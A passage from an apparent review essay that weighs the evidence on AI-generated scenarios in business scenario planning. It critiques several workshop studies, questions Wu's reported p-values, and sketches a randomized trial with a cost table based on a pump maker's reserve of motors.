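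The design of both studies largely determined the result. Goodwin and colleagues generated demand at random around a fixed average of 125 units, so the scenarios could add no accurate information and could only distract. Healey and Hodgkinson's game rewarded change, so anything that made players more willing to change would have looked like an improvement. A fair test needs some situations in which the old plan is still the right one.

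### Tests with AI-written scenarios

Most of the evidence on scenarios written with AI is what people said afterwards. For *The Time Machine*, Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2025) held six workshops with 222 people, including hospital executives, academics and environmentalists. Groups proposed a hypothesis about the future and picked up to four trends, which GPT-4 turned into a scenario. The researchers concluded that the tool is good at fostering debate and new ideas.

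This conclusion rests on participants' yes-or-no answers about whether each scenario generated debate and whether it contributed new ideas. Depending on the workshop, between 47% and 94% said yes to the first question and between 50% and 100% to the second. No group discussed the same trends without the tool, and people at a workshop about the future would probably have debated without it. The researchers also changed the prompt and the type of hypothesis along the way, so it's unclear why some workshops scored higher than others.

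A scenario can start a debate by getting something wrong, so the debate alone is a poor reason to praise it. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop on recycling in the Swedish municipality of Borås, where ChatGPT treated as good some trends that participants had considered bad, which led to a useful discussion.

Wu's study has a comparison group, though a very small one. Thirty-two managers from three Taiwanese firms took part in four-hour workshops. Ten used whiteboards and sticky notes, and 22 used an assistant built on Google's Gemini. The AI groups rated the process as a more efficient use of time (4.41 out of 5, against 3.40) and were more satisfied with the insights (4.27 against 3.80). Wu reports the difference in satisfaction as statistically significant (p = 0.040), but the averages and standard deviations in the paper give a p-value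 of about 0.10, which would not normally count as significant.

The two workshops that used AI also produced more material than the one that didn't. They listed an average of 25.5 outside forces that could affect the business and 12.5 strategic options, compared with 14 and 7 in the workshop without AI. All three workshops ended with three scenarios. Wu gives p-values of 0.055 and 0.088 for the differences in forces and options, but recalculating them from the published figures gives about 0.23 and 0.28. Because only one workshop ran without AI, nobody can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the firm.

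The study also reports better decisions in the AI groups, but it measured decision quality with a questionnaire that the managers filled in after the workshop. Another questionnaire, given before and after, asked about their decision-making style. Both the whiteboard and AI groups described themselves as more intuitive afterwards. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) reports the same shift among participants at four companies. The whiteboard group's score for rational decision-making fell by 0.93 points and the AI groups' by 0.28. Wu sees the smaller drop as a sign that AI preserves analytical rigour. But four hours is unlikely to have changed how experienced managers usually decide, and their answers may only reflect how they had spent the morning.

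All these studies have the same weakness as the exercise players' ratings in Singapore, which is that people can enjoy a process without learning anything from it. As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have randomly assigned decision-makers to AI-written scenarios and then scored their choices.

### Is the value in making the scenarios?

Many planners would say that such a trial tests the wrong thing, because managers learn by making scenarios rather than reading them. To choose the drivers, the purchasing manager has to talk to the finance director, and each learns what the other takes for granted. People who had no part in the work are also less likely to act on it. Persson and colleagues quote Pierre Wack's warning that such material can be "like water on a stone". On this view, having a model write the scenarios removes the useful part of the exercise.

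The Swedish workshop tried to keep people involved. Ten managers chose one direction for each of seven trends, such as whether energy would be cheap or scarce, and ChatGPT wrote the scenarios from their choices. Six of the managers answered a survey some weeks later. Five gave 4 out of 5 to the statement that creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it, and one gave 3. The managers had been listening to a presentation while the facilitator worked with ChatGPT, so just choosing the directions may create some sense of ownership. But the wording of the statement came close to suggesting the answer, there was no comparison group, and the person who gave 3 remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios.

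Ownership can also bias people, who tend to overvalue things they have made. Balarezo and Nielsen cite research in which merely treating a hypothesis as true for a while increased confidence in it. Persson and colleagues checked for this and concluded that making a scenario did not bias people towards it, because only half of the six thought their own was the best picture of the future. Random picks among the four scenarios would have given a quarter, but six answers are too few to show whether there was a bias.

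The argument is also weaker than it seems, because scenarios can influence people who did not write them. The experts in Phadnis and colleagues' workshops received their scenarios in a brochure a few days earlier, discussed them for a morning, and still changed their recommendations. Participants in the fishery experiment didn't write their scenarios either. At Shell, Wack made his scenarios effective by fitting them to the managers' deepest concerns, which is different from having the managers write them. Most people who receive scenarios never had a chance to help write them. For example, most of the pandemic scenarios that Crawford and Wright collected had no input from decision-makers.

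How people use the time AI saves probably matters more than whether AI or a person writes the scenarios. OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, describes a session in which the organisers had minutes for work that normally takes weeks, so they used AI to generate the scenarios. Participants may lose little if they then spend the afternoon debating what each scenario would mean for them. The planners' objection seems right if the company instead cancels the workshop and emails everyone the scenarios, though nobody has compared the two approaches.

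### A feasible trial

The pump maker's decision would make a good test case because it has a numerical answer. About 200 professional supply managers would each read the same file on the company and choose a reserve. A computer would randomly assign them to three groups. One group would also read four scenarios by human planners, and another would read four by a model. Nobody would know who wrote the scenarios. The third group should get extra background reading of the same length instead, because otherwise the other two might do better just from spending longer thinking.

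As in a rating study, the test would need more than one set of scenarios from each side. Ten teams of planners should each write a set, and the model should write ten sets in separate runs, so that about seven people read each set. Both sides would get the same documents, and all the sets would go through the same plausibility check.

The organisers would score each choice on cases that neither the participants nor the scenario writers had seen. A separate team could prepare and seal 20 imaginary years, based on records of real shipping delays, before anyone writes a scenario. The scores would depend heavily on the mix of years. Suppose that 14 are quiet, two have a 6-day delay, two a 12-day delay, one a 22-day delay and one a 28-day delay. Each day's worth of reserve costs €10,000 a year to hold, and each day the factory stands still costs €120,000. The table shows the average yearly cost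 in thousands of euros.

| Reserve | 14 quiet years | 6 disrupted years | All 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 motors | 100 | 780 | 304 |
| 20,000 motors | 200 | 400 | 260 |
| 22,000 motors | 220 | 340 | **256** |
| 28,000 motors | 280 | **280** | 280 |

Scoring the trial on all 20 years would penalise overreaction as well as too little preparation, and 28,000 motors would be a worse choice than the present 20,000. If only the disrupted years counted, the scenarios that frightened people most would score best. The organisers should publish the scoring rule in advance, and could report the largest regret alongside the average cost.

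With about 64 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 250 people per group, and somewhat more if the scenario sets vary a lot in quality. Having each person make decisions for several companies would make the scores less noisy. The researchers would need an equivalence test to claim that AI scenarios are as good as human ones.

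A fourth group could test the planners' objection by spending the same amount of time making scenarios with the model's help. If its members chose better than people who only read the model's scenarios, that would be the first good evidence that the benefit comes from making scenarios.

A single session can't show whether scenarios help a company that uses them year after year, as Shell does. The result might also apply only to stocks of motors. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, 2022) distinguishes direct replication, which repeats the same experiment, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in another way. In a conceptual replication here, hospital managers could decide how many spare beds to keep for the winter.
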